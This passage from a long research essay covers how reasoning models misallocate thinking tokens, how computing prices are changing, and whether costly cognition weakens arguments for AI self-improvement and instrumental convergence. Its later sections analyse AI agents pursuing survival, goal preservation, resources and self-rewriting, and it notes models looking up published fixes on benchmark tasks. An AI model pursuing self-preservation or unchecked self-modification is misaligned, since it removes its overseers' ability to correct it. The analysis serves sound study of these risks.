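A question's position mattered most, with an average correlation of −0.34. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran out of tokens before the end. In the 20-question exams, the smaller models used no tokens on about half the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash used none on 69%. Harder questions got more tokens, but this effect weakened as the budget tightened. This suggests that the models kept going when they got stuck on a hard question, rather than deciding in advance to give it more tokens.

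Answering questions in order does no harm if a model has enough tokens for all of them. Suppose instead that it has 6,000 tokens and three questions. The first is worth 2 points and takes 6,000 tokens, the second is worth 5 and takes 2,000, and the third is worth 8 and takes 4,000. Answering in order earns 2 points, while skipping the first question earns 13.

To find out which questions each model should have chosen, Fan and colleagues had it solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They ranked the questions by points per token used, giving zero to any the model got wrong. In ten-question exams with random point values, 59% of the questions the models attempted were among the top-ranked ones, the same as expected by chance, while 76% were among the earliest in the exam. About a third of the tokens went to questions the model had failed even with the large budget. One attempt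 is only a rough guide to how many tokens a question needs, but models choosing by value should still have beaten chance.

With the planning prompt, models were told that questions differ in difficulty and that they should budget wisely. They spread their tokens over more questions but were no better at choosing between them. In the 20-question exams, DeepSeek-V4 Pro followed the given order more closely than it did without the prompt. The two DeepSeek-V4 models, which were among the stronger ones, scored 16 and 19 points lower when the hardest questions came first and were worth the least than when the easiest came first.

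The last row of the table compares the shared budget with solving each question separately on an equal share of the tokens. At 20 questions, all seven models did better with equal shares. With separate prompts, a model also doesn't have to handle 20 questions at once, so bad allocation may not explain the whole gap. Reasoning models most likely allocate tokens poorly because developers usually train them on one problem at a time, so the models get no practice at abandoning one question to save tokens for another.

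### Planning before any work

In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) tested planning on its own. A model saw about 30 problems and a budget equal to half the tokens it had earlier used on them. It then had to commit to which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to spend on each. The researchers scored the plan from 0, for working in random order, to 1, for a planner who knew exactly which problems the model could solve and how many tokens each would take. They tested 20 models, including some from the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 families.

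The average score was 0.10 when the token numbers were only advice, and −0.60 when they were binding. The binding rule is harsh, because a problem scores nothing if it is allocated even one token fewer than the model used on it earlier. The random order used for comparison didn't face this rule. But the plans were poor even allowing for that, since replacing the models' numbers with equal shares of the budget recovered 57% of the difference between the two scores. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta used only problems the models had already solved, binding plans still scored below zero in 66 of 71 sets.

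Models did better at leaving out questions that had no answer. Models tested both ways left out 26% of these questions without reasoning and 47% with it.

### Thinking past the answer

A model can also waste tokens on a single question. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled chains of reasoning from six open models with up to about 32 billion parameters. They cut each chain at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy had first reached its peak, and answers from the full chain were 9 percentage points less accurate than answers from the best cut. Most of the late steps changed nothing, so their value of computation was negative if tokens cost anything.

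The 9-point loss is probably an overestimate, because Guan and colleagues chose the best cut using the same answers they used to score it. Suppose a model would be right half the time wherever one cut its chain. With 32 cuts and 16 answers at each, the luckiest cut would score about 75%, and the chain would seem to lose 25 points when it had lost none. Their estimate that perfect stopping would raise accuracy from 72% to 81% is probably too high for the same reason.

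Longer attempts at the same problem also tend to be worse. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, cite a test on competition problems that models answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. In 72% of these problems, longer attempts were more likely to be wrong. But a model may write more because it is already struggling, so this doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors.

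### When more thinking lowers accuracy

A better test is to vary how much a model thinks and measure the effect. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, testing nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, on tasks designed to expose failures.

In the simplest task, the prompt gives you an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was probabilities, and to about 80% when it was code. It often reached the simple answer and then went back to the distractions. As o3's reasoning got longer, its accuracy was stable with the probabilities and improved with the code.

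Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. When Claude Opus 4 didn't reason, it relied on hours of study, the best predictor. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predict grades much less well. The extra cues made its predictions worse, as in less-is-more effects in people. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

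When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, results on logic puzzles were mixed. When the models chose for themselves, longer answers were less accurate, but the comparison Huang and colleagues cite has the same weakness as this one. More reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests, so the failures seem to depend on the task containing something misleading.

### Effort settings on newer models

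Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. At higher effort, the models usually solved more tasks in total but failed some they had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at "high" and 73 at "xhigh". But each of these tasks ran only once. In a follow-up with four runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance, so this is weak evidence that more thought makes newer models worse.

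The evidence of waste is stronger. On software tasks that it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $0.27 each at low effort and $1.24 at the highest. Some of the extra work was looking up published fixes, which the model did in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at "xhigh". When Sun and colleagues removed access to these fixes, its success rate at "xhigh" fell from 77% to 59%.

Models that were asked to pick an effort level from a task's description did not consistently beat random choice. It worked better to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if a check showed that the answer was wrong. On the command-line tasks, this rule raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83% to 89% and cut its cost by 17%. The rule needs a reliable check, which many users don't have, and part of its advantage comes from getting a second attempt.

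Other studies of 2026 models show that the value of extra thought depends heavily on the task:

- In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy on chains of statements about what is in front of what rose by 21 points between no reasoning and low effort. Medium and high effort stayed nearly perfect on much longer chains, but even high effort made many errors on the longest.
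- In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to "xhigh" multiplied the cost of a visual question by nearly a hundred and raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. Spending 31 times more on Claude Fable 5 brought no gain. The models were missing details in the image, and thinking longer didn't help them see more.
- In *Reveree* (2026), which tests how well agents work out what a compiled program does, Claude Opus scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra-high. These scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so each step up may have lost a single challenge.

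### Signals of when to stop

A model that fails to stop in time may still carry information about when it should. Huang and colleagues looked for this information in small open models. A model normally picks each next token at random according to its probabilities. They instead kept several partial chains going at once and, at each step, continued those with the highest average probability per token. On 100 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 84% of the time with normal sampling, using 3,126 thinking tokens. With four chains in parallel, it was right 92% of the time, and the chain it kept had 2,213 thinking tokens. The model was also confident about stopping by the time these chains reached a possible end.

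This search uses more tokens in total than one normal chain, because it keeps four chains going. But the short chains it finds are useful for training. When Huang and colleagues trained models on short chains found by a similar search, the models became more accurate and more concise on six maths benchmarks, with no search needed at run time.

*Stop Spinning Wheels* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tracks the token that ends a model's reasoning. The model gives this token some probability at every step, so tracking it takes almost no extra compute. Around the time the model first reaches a definite answer, the token climbs quickly in the ranking of likely next tokens, but the model usually keeps reasoning. Stopping when the token stayed near the top of the ranking cut token use by more than 30% on average in Qwen3 models, with accuracy about the same or slightly better. So these models have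 a usable estimate of when they are done, but they stop later than it indicates.

### Agents that choose their next computation

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent that reasons explicitly about what to compute next. A controller notes what the work so far has established, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and sends instructions to workers, which are other copies of the model. It weighs the options in words, without calculating a value of computation. The controller's own calls to the model count against the budget, so its deliberation has to improve the results enough to make up for the budget it uses.

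The researchers compared the deliberating agent with one that had the same workers but chose each step in a single call. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on proofs, visual puzzles, long reasoning problems and rebuilding a program from its behaviour. At the largest budgets, the deliberating agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by about 4 points on average. Its controller could also judge the work better than the workers did. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on proofs, the controller ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88% of the time, while the workers' own confidence ratings did so 55% of the time.

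At small budgets, deliberation could hurt more than it helped. When Claude Opus 4.8 rebuilt programs with 400 calls, the deliberating agent scored 57% and the simpler one scored 63%. With 1,200 calls, the deliberating agent led by 67% to 65%.

The comparisons also don't hold the amount of computation fixed. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 1,200 calls, the simpler agent stopped after about 18% of them and scored 64%, while the deliberating agent used roughly five times as many and scored 71.5%. Whether the simpler agent stopped too early depends on whether the higher score is worth the extra calls, and the benchmark doesn't define how to weigh one against the other.

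*PORA* (2026) describes a controller that does weigh the predicted benefit of longer reasoning against a learned price for the remaining budget. This price plays the same role as λ in rational inattention. The controller's designers ran an agent from the same point in a task with a longer and a shorter reasoning allowance for the next step, and recorded how the whole task turned out. The controller learned to predict the benefit of longer reasoning from these pairs.

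### Models that think when told not to

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still reasoned in their visible answers with thinking mode off or at its minimum. The researchers then also told the models to answer directly without reasoning.

| Type of question | Answers with visible reasoning, thinking off | The same, when told to answer directly | Effect of the instruction on accuracy |
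|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | Small |
| Open-ended maths | 99.7% | 62% | About 15 points lower |

Users who want to pay for fewer tokens can't rely on either control. But this behaviour looks like better metareasoning than the exam results, because the models kept their reasoning most where dropping it would have reduced accuracy most. They may just have learned to write out working for maths, but the form of the question also matters. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same maths problems in two forms, and it reasoned visibly in 37% of answers when checking a proposed solution and in 90% when producing one.

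### The strongest models of late 2026

Most of these studies used models that developers have since replaced, and the clearest failures come from the weaker models. Fan and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests the scientific judgement of agents that run experiments, is the only one of these studies to include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It found that the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Newer models may therefore gain more from extra thought, which would make the harm that Gema and colleagues found less common.

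Deciding where to spend extra thought is a different skill from using it well, and may not improve at the same rate. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta found that models that solved more problems were not consistently better at planning. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 are far more capable than the models in the exam study, but they still couldn't reliably choose their own effort level.

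## What falling computing costs change

As tokens get cheaper, wasting them matters less, and an agent should also think more. In the theories of costly information, how much more accurate the agent should become depends heavily on the kind of problem it faces.

### A hundredfold cut in the information price

With an information price λ of 2 and an expected loss of 4 from learning nothing, the rationally inattentive agent that had to match an unknown number acquired one bit of information and left a quarter of the variance unresolved.

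If λ falls to 0.02, the unresolved share of the variance falls in proportion, to 0.0025, though it stays above zero at any positive price. This reduction takes only about 3.3 more bits, because each bit removes three-quarters of the remaining variance. The agent's spending on information drops from 1.39 to 0.06.

The agent also starts to consider matters it used to ignore. Suppose it faces one large matter, ten smaller ones, a hundred smaller still and a thousand tiny ones, all independent.

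| Number of matters | Loss from ignoring each | Bits spent on each at λ = 2 | Bits spent on each at λ = 0.02 | Share unresolved at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.3 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The agent now buys about 131 bits instead of one, and its total spending rises from 1.39 to 1.82 even though each bit is a hundred times cheaper. Its expected loss from ignorance falls from 13 to 5.1, of which 4 comes from the thousand matters it still ignores. If there had been fewer small matters, its spending would have fallen.

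### Problems that grow faster than prices fall

An agent also has to compute what its information implies, which can take exponential time. The table shows what an agent gains on the same budget when the price of computing falls a thousandfold.

| Task | Gain |
|---|---|
| A calculation whose time is proportional to the size of the problem | A problem 1,000 times larger |
| Averaging independent random samples | A typical error about 32 times smaller |
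| Adding up every combination of yes-or-no variables | 10 more variables |

The last gain is so small because ten more yes-or-no facts multiply the number of combinations by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If a doctor's computer could list every combination of 30 facts about a patient, a roughly thousandfold fall in computing costs would let it do the same for only 40. If prices fell tenfold every year, going from 30 facts to 300 would take about 81 years. An agent gains far more from finding structure in the problem, or from accepting an approximate answer, than from waiting for cheaper machines.

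### How fast prices have fallen

Researchers measure the price of a fixed level of performance by picking a benchmark score, finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date and fitting a trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, did this on six benchmarks up to early 2025 and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024 the model Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens. The fastest falls were also the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

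These are prices per token, and reasoning models use many more tokens per question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, then estimated how fast the price fell for a given score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
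|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software data are consistent with no fall in computing costs. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching a given score fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can run and which should therefore sell for little more than they cost to run. Dividing out a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs left an improvement of about threefold a year, which includes gains from better training data and from small models trained to copy larger ones. When all open-weight models are included, the estimated improvement drops to 1.9-fold on AIME and disappears on GPQA Diamond.

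Some of these gains may also be out of reach for an agent with little computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites another study by Gundlach and colleagues, which explained a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The study attributed all but about 2.6-fold of that gain to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the computation.

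*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also found that token prices fell, by about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier. These declines are much slower than the decline at fixed performance, presumably because the models in each tier also improved.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens, and that December GPT-5.2 used 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year overall. It warns that small models trained to copy larger ones seem brittle and may do better on benchmarks than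 in real use.

### Why spending has risen anyway

Users have spent much of the savings on harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

AI agents may be getting more expensive per hour of human work they do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart to estimate agents' hourly costs. The chart shows each model's time horizon rising with its budget per task and then levelling off. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an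 hour at its most economical point and $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its most economical point and $13 at its full horizon. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

The evidence is thin, because the chart covers only a few models, which developers have since far surpassed. Ord also notes that METR seems to have estimated OpenAI's prices from those of an older model. Dividing a budget by the time horizon can also overstate the cost, because the budget has to cover the most expensive tasks a model solves, and most tasks use less. Epoch AI objects that Ord considered only new frontier models. If a task costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it, and the price falls tenfold a year, it will cost $500 two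 years later. Both arguments can be right, since the newest abilities can cost more each year while last year's become much cheaper.

Spending inside AI companies has grown very fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The median was near zero in February and about $150 in June, according to a chart from the report that Willison (2026) describes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the recent doubling time at roughly a month. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer whose 100 agents ran up that bill, which would be about $300,000 with optimisation. These users behave like the agent with many small matters, which spent more in total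 when information became cheaper.

### Dearer hardware in 2026

The price of thinking also depends on hardware, and some hardware became much more expensive in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that third-quarter revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose only about 4%. The same amount of memory therefore cost about 4.5 times as much on average. AI systems need fast memory because a model has to read its weights and its record of the conversation for every token it writes.

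Forecasters disagree about when the shortage will end:

- The memory maker Micron has already committed most of next year's supply, according to Swain (2026), in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*.
- The head of Team Group, another memory company, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028, as Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports.
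- The research firm TrendForce expects prices to stabilise in 2027 and drop in 2028, according to Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*.

Some processors have also become more expensive to rent. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year contract for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips available also changed, so the medians are only a rough guide to how prices changed.

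Better algorithms can outweigh these increases. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 3.2 and hardware a factor of 1.4. If computing had instead become 38% more expensive over the year, as the H100 contract did in five months, the price would still have fallen 2.3-fold.

Demand could keep pushing hardware prices up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce with a large open model. It estimates that this capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand grow about tenfold. If that continues, Epoch AI expects access to the strongest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which would also be improving.

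### Why cheap thinking still has a price

Even an agent that owns its computer gives something up when it thinks, because it could have used the computer for something else. Suppose the agent can process only two bits and has two matters to consider, each with an expected loss of 4 if ignored. It uses one bit on each, and a little more capacity would be worth 2 per nat. If a third matter comes up with an expected loss of 64 if ignored, the agent should use both bits on that one. A little more capacity is then worth 8 per nat, so the information price has quadrupled although the computer is the same.

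OpenAI reports that in August 2026 it restricted where its researchers could run its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing they used for training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59%. Their increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop, so computing that one project couldn't use was still valuable to others.

Deadlines also still limit how long an agent can think, even when computing is cheap. Providers lower the price of a token by serving many users on the same chips at once, but beyond a certain point this slows each user's answer. Epoch AI assumes in its model that a user will accept 35 tokens a second. At that speed, 100,000 tokens of reasoning take about 48 minutes, whatever their price. Running parts of the reasoning in parallel saves time only if those parts don't depend on one another.

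Cheaper computing doesn't shorten a drug or crop trial or reduce the number of subjects it needs. If thinking accounts for 80% of the cost of answering a question and experiments for 20%, making thinking a hundred times cheaper cuts the total only about fivefold. More thought can help an agent choose better experiments or learn more from each one, but OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate.

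Rivals can use cheaper computing as well. A chess program that searches ten times as many positions gains little if its opponent does the same. In cryptography, the defender has the advantage when an attacker has no better method than trying every key. Lengthening the key by ten bits takes the defender very little extra work and cancels a thousandfold fall in the attacker's computing costs.

Physics also limits how far the energy used in computing can fall. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a kilowatt-hour is enough for at most about 2⁹⁰ erasures. A program that erased one bit for each combination of 140 yes-or-no variables would use more than thirty times the electricity the world generates in a year. The limit matters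 little for ordinary thinking, since current AI chips use tens of millions of times this energy per bit for a single low-precision operation. Charles Bennett also showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing its intermediate results, but the number of steps in an exhaustive search would still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### Whether inattention fades with capability

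The case that inattention fades is strong for any fixed list of questions. If the information price fell fivefold a year, like the price of a given benchmark score, the hundredfold fall in the first example would take less than three years. The agent that never bet on the rare third state would start to look for it after about three months. Also, once developers have trained a fact or a skill into a model, every copy has it, so the cost per use can become tiny.

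More capable agents, however, take on tasks that nobody gave their predecessors, and they have more valuable uses for each hour of computing. The unresolved share of the variance depends on λ relative to the stakes. If better opportunities make an hour of an agent's computing ten times more valuable, and the loss from each error also grows tenfold, the share doesn't change. Rising spending on computing is consistent with this, but it isn't conclusive, because people would also spend more if they were using cheaper computing to resolve their remaining uncertainty.

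The two sides are partly discussing different questions. Capable agents will probably know the answers to almost all the questions people now find worth asking, unless those answers need exponential searches or slow experiments. They should be ignorant mostly about those hard problems and about matters too small or too new to have been worth thinking through, so a benchmark of familiar questions would miss most of their ignorance.

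## Whether costly cognition weakens the case for self-improvement

An agent can use cheaper computing to think more with the mind it has, or to improve that mind, for example by rewriting its code or training a larger network. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2009) predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would improve itself and converge on one kind of design. One of his examples is a robot built only to win chess games, which has a reason to improve its algorithms because better ones win more games. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) lists five intermediate goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Better cognition is on the list because smarter agents make better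 decisions, which help with almost any goal.

This argument gives an agent a reason to become smarter, but it leaves out the resources needed to do so. Bostrom and Omohundro both considered those resources elsewhere.

### The sea squirt and the insect

Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to seek forms of intelligence it has no use for. A bookmaker can take money from someone whose probabilities contradict each other by offering bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. But someone who never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, can save the effort of removing the contradictions. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. If knowledge and intelligence take time, storage or processing, an agent may prefer to have less of both.

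Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently and digests part of its own brain.

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, accepts that finding the fully rational action takes too much computation in most environments. He therefore studies systems that come as close to full rationality as their computing resources allow, much like bounded-optimal programs. As resources grow, the best design changes from fixed responses to simple learning, then to deliberation and metareasoning, and eventually to a system that can redesign itself.

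He also plots the best design's expected utility against its computing resources. The curve never falls, because an agent can leave spare resources unused. It usually flattens, because the first resources capture the broad structure of the environment and later ones add only nuances. Someone dividing resources among several agents should stop adding to each one when the slope of its curve equals the marginal cost of resources. In a simple enough niche, an insect's small brain may be a better use of resources than a mammal's larger one.

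Omohundro expects weak systems to keep gaining resources and improving themselves until they can act fully on their motivations. That doesn't follow if returns diminish, because an agent has no reason to go past the point where the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost unless the cost falls or it finds more to do.

### When an upgrade pays for itself

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each correct decision and nothing for each wrong one, and it gets 10% of its decisions wrong. An upgrade that halves its error rate costs 100. The upgrade raises average earnings by 0.05 per decision, so it is worth buying only if the agent has more than 2,000 decisions left to make. Halving the error rate again at the same cost would add only 0.025 per decision, so the agent would need more than 4,000 decisions left.

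An agent with 10,000 decisions ahead of it should buy three upgrades, which gain it 500, 250 and 125. A fourth would gain only 62.5, less than it costs, so the agent stops with an error rate of 1.25%, even if more upgrades are available. It would buy more if the stakes were higher. If each right decision earned 100, just over 20 decisions would pay for the first upgrade.

Upgrades are much more attractive for software because an improved program can run on any number of machines, while a person who studies for a year can't copy what they learned to a colleague. Suppose a thousand copies of the agent make 100 decisions each. One copy would gain only 5 from the first upgrade and should not upgrade if it is acting alone. Together the copies make 100,000 decisions, which justifies six upgrades and brings the error rate down to about 0.16%. A general-purpose model that answers millions of questions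 a day easily makes enough decisions to justify upgrading.

Copying spreads only one-time costs, such as research and training. If the more accurate program also needs extra computation worth 0.06 per decision, the 0.05 gained by halving the error rate from 10% leaves a net loss of 0.01 per decision, regardless of the number of copies. Copying also strengthens the case for an upgrade only if the agent deciding on it cares about the other copies' results. If its goal covers only its own 100 decisions, an upgrade that needs no extra computation is still worth only 5 to it.

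### Worth having but not worth pursuing

Bostrom infers that because better cognition would help with most goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow rejects this step in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on its usefulness, costs and risks, and on the alternatives. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by Thorstad, also separates the claim that something would be useful from the claim that agents are likely to pursue it.

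Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to make itself smarter, you would wait longer for the milk. Having more options also makes choosing take longer, so an agent may reasonably prefer a short list that someone else has drawn up.

Defenders of the thesis reply that self-improvement would cost a superintelligence so little that it would do it anyway. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, while the thesis is supposed to hold for almost any goal. That is a good answer when the cost is a matter of taste, but it is less convincing for time and computing, because an agent that uses them on itself can't use them on its goal, whatever the goal is. The agent gives up less as computing gets cheaper, and the price of a fixed level of AI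 performance has been falling severalfold a year.

Gallow's answer also applies to sceptics, who can't simply assume that the costs are high. If an agent has no other use for its computing power in pursuing its goal, self-improvement may cost it nothing it cares about.

### Goals drawn at random

Gallow also asks what an agent would do if its goals were drawn at random from all possible goals. In his model, each possible outcome gets a value drawn independently from the same bell curve, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Either of any two options is equally likely to be better, but when there are three or more, the agent is more likely to choose options with predictable results.

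For instance, suppose two options each lead to one certain outcome, and a third leads to either of two other outcomes with equal probability. The agent will pick each certain option about 35% of the time and the uncertain one about 30%. The uncertain option's value is the average of two random numbers, and an average is less likely to be extremely high than a single random number.

Gallow finds that such an agent also tends to keep its options open and, in many decisions, to preserve its present goals. He finds no bias towards cognitive enhancement. If anything, he thinks enhancement leaves more to chance, because an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter.

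A reader of Gallow's forum draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that he was comparing the wrong things. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, almost all the best plans may start with the same step.

Suppose an agent has ten moves to reach a target on a line. The target is equally likely to be anywhere up to 100 steps away in either direction, and each move covers at most one step. The agent can spend its first move on an upgrade that lets each later move cover up to ten steps. It can then travel 90 steps instead of 10, which gets it closer to the target in 90% of cases. But if the upgrade took nine moves, the agent could still travel only 10 steps, and no target would make the upgrade worthwhile.

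Gallow replied that plans that start by gaining power are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The reader's objection is sound, because there can be a strong tendency towards upgrades even when individual plans are tied. Whether that tendency exists depends on how much the upgrade costs and how much it adds, as the example shows.

Other readers criticised the random draw itself. One pointed out that similar outcomes should have similar values, which the model rules out. Another argued that the only relevant distribution of goals is the one that training produces. Training can also affect how an agent treats the cost of thought. A model trained with a length penalty may think briefly even when more thought would cost its user almost nothing.

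### Agents that make mistakes when they rewrite themselves

An agent's upgrade can also go wrong. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues proved that being able to rewrite itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent, provided the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that this guarantee fails for agents whose choices are only nearly optimal.

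Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies the value of later rewards by γ for each step of delay, so its whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). At the start, it makes choices that are worth at most ε less than the best possible. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so the agent may accept a rewrite that does great damage later. The expected loss at step t can reach about

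min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

With γ = 0.99, the agent's future is worth at most 100. If ε is 1, the possible loss is 2.7 at step 101, about 20 at step 301, and the full 100 by step 460. Cutting ε to 0.1 only postpones total loss to about step 690.

Errors in the agent's world model don't build up in this way. Suppose the agent always takes the best action according to its beliefs, but its probabilities for what it will observe next can be off by up to 0.001. With the same γ, it can lose at most about 18 out of 100, at step 460 as well as at step 1, because it never accepts a rewrite that it believes is harmful, and its beliefs stay nearly right. For an agent that can rewrite itself, a slightly inaccurate world model is therefore less dangerous in the long run than slightly careless choices.

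These are worst cases that assume the agent can rewrite itself without limit and nobody corrects it. An agent that really cares so little about the distant future would not mind the later losses, but the people relying on it might. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to change itself.

The agent may have good reason to be reluctant to upgrade. Suppose each upgrade in the earlier example has a 1% chance of introducing a hidden fault that makes every later decision wrong. The table shows how many decisions the agent must have left for each upgrade to make up for its cost of 100.

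| Change in error rate | Decisions needed, no risk | Decisions needed, 1% risk of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 2,000 | about 2,500 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 4,000 | about 6,600 |
| 2.5% to 1.25% | 8,000 | about 38,000 |
| 1.25% to 0.625% | 16,000 | never worthwhile |

The last upgrade would lower the error rate by less than the risk of a fault would raise it, so it would not be worthwhile even if a billion copies used it. Testing would reduce that risk, but it also takes time and computing.

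### Whether one improvement pays for the next

An agent may have good reason to improve itself a few times and still run out of improvements worth making. How far it can go depends on what Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If each unit of improvement lets an agent make k more, one unit grows to a total of 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. In the first reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

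Yudkowsky sets out an argument for each range of k:

- **Below 1:** On many problems, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. If w units of work bring an improvement of log(w), a million units bring about 13.8, and reinvesting that 13.8 adds only about 0.00001 more.
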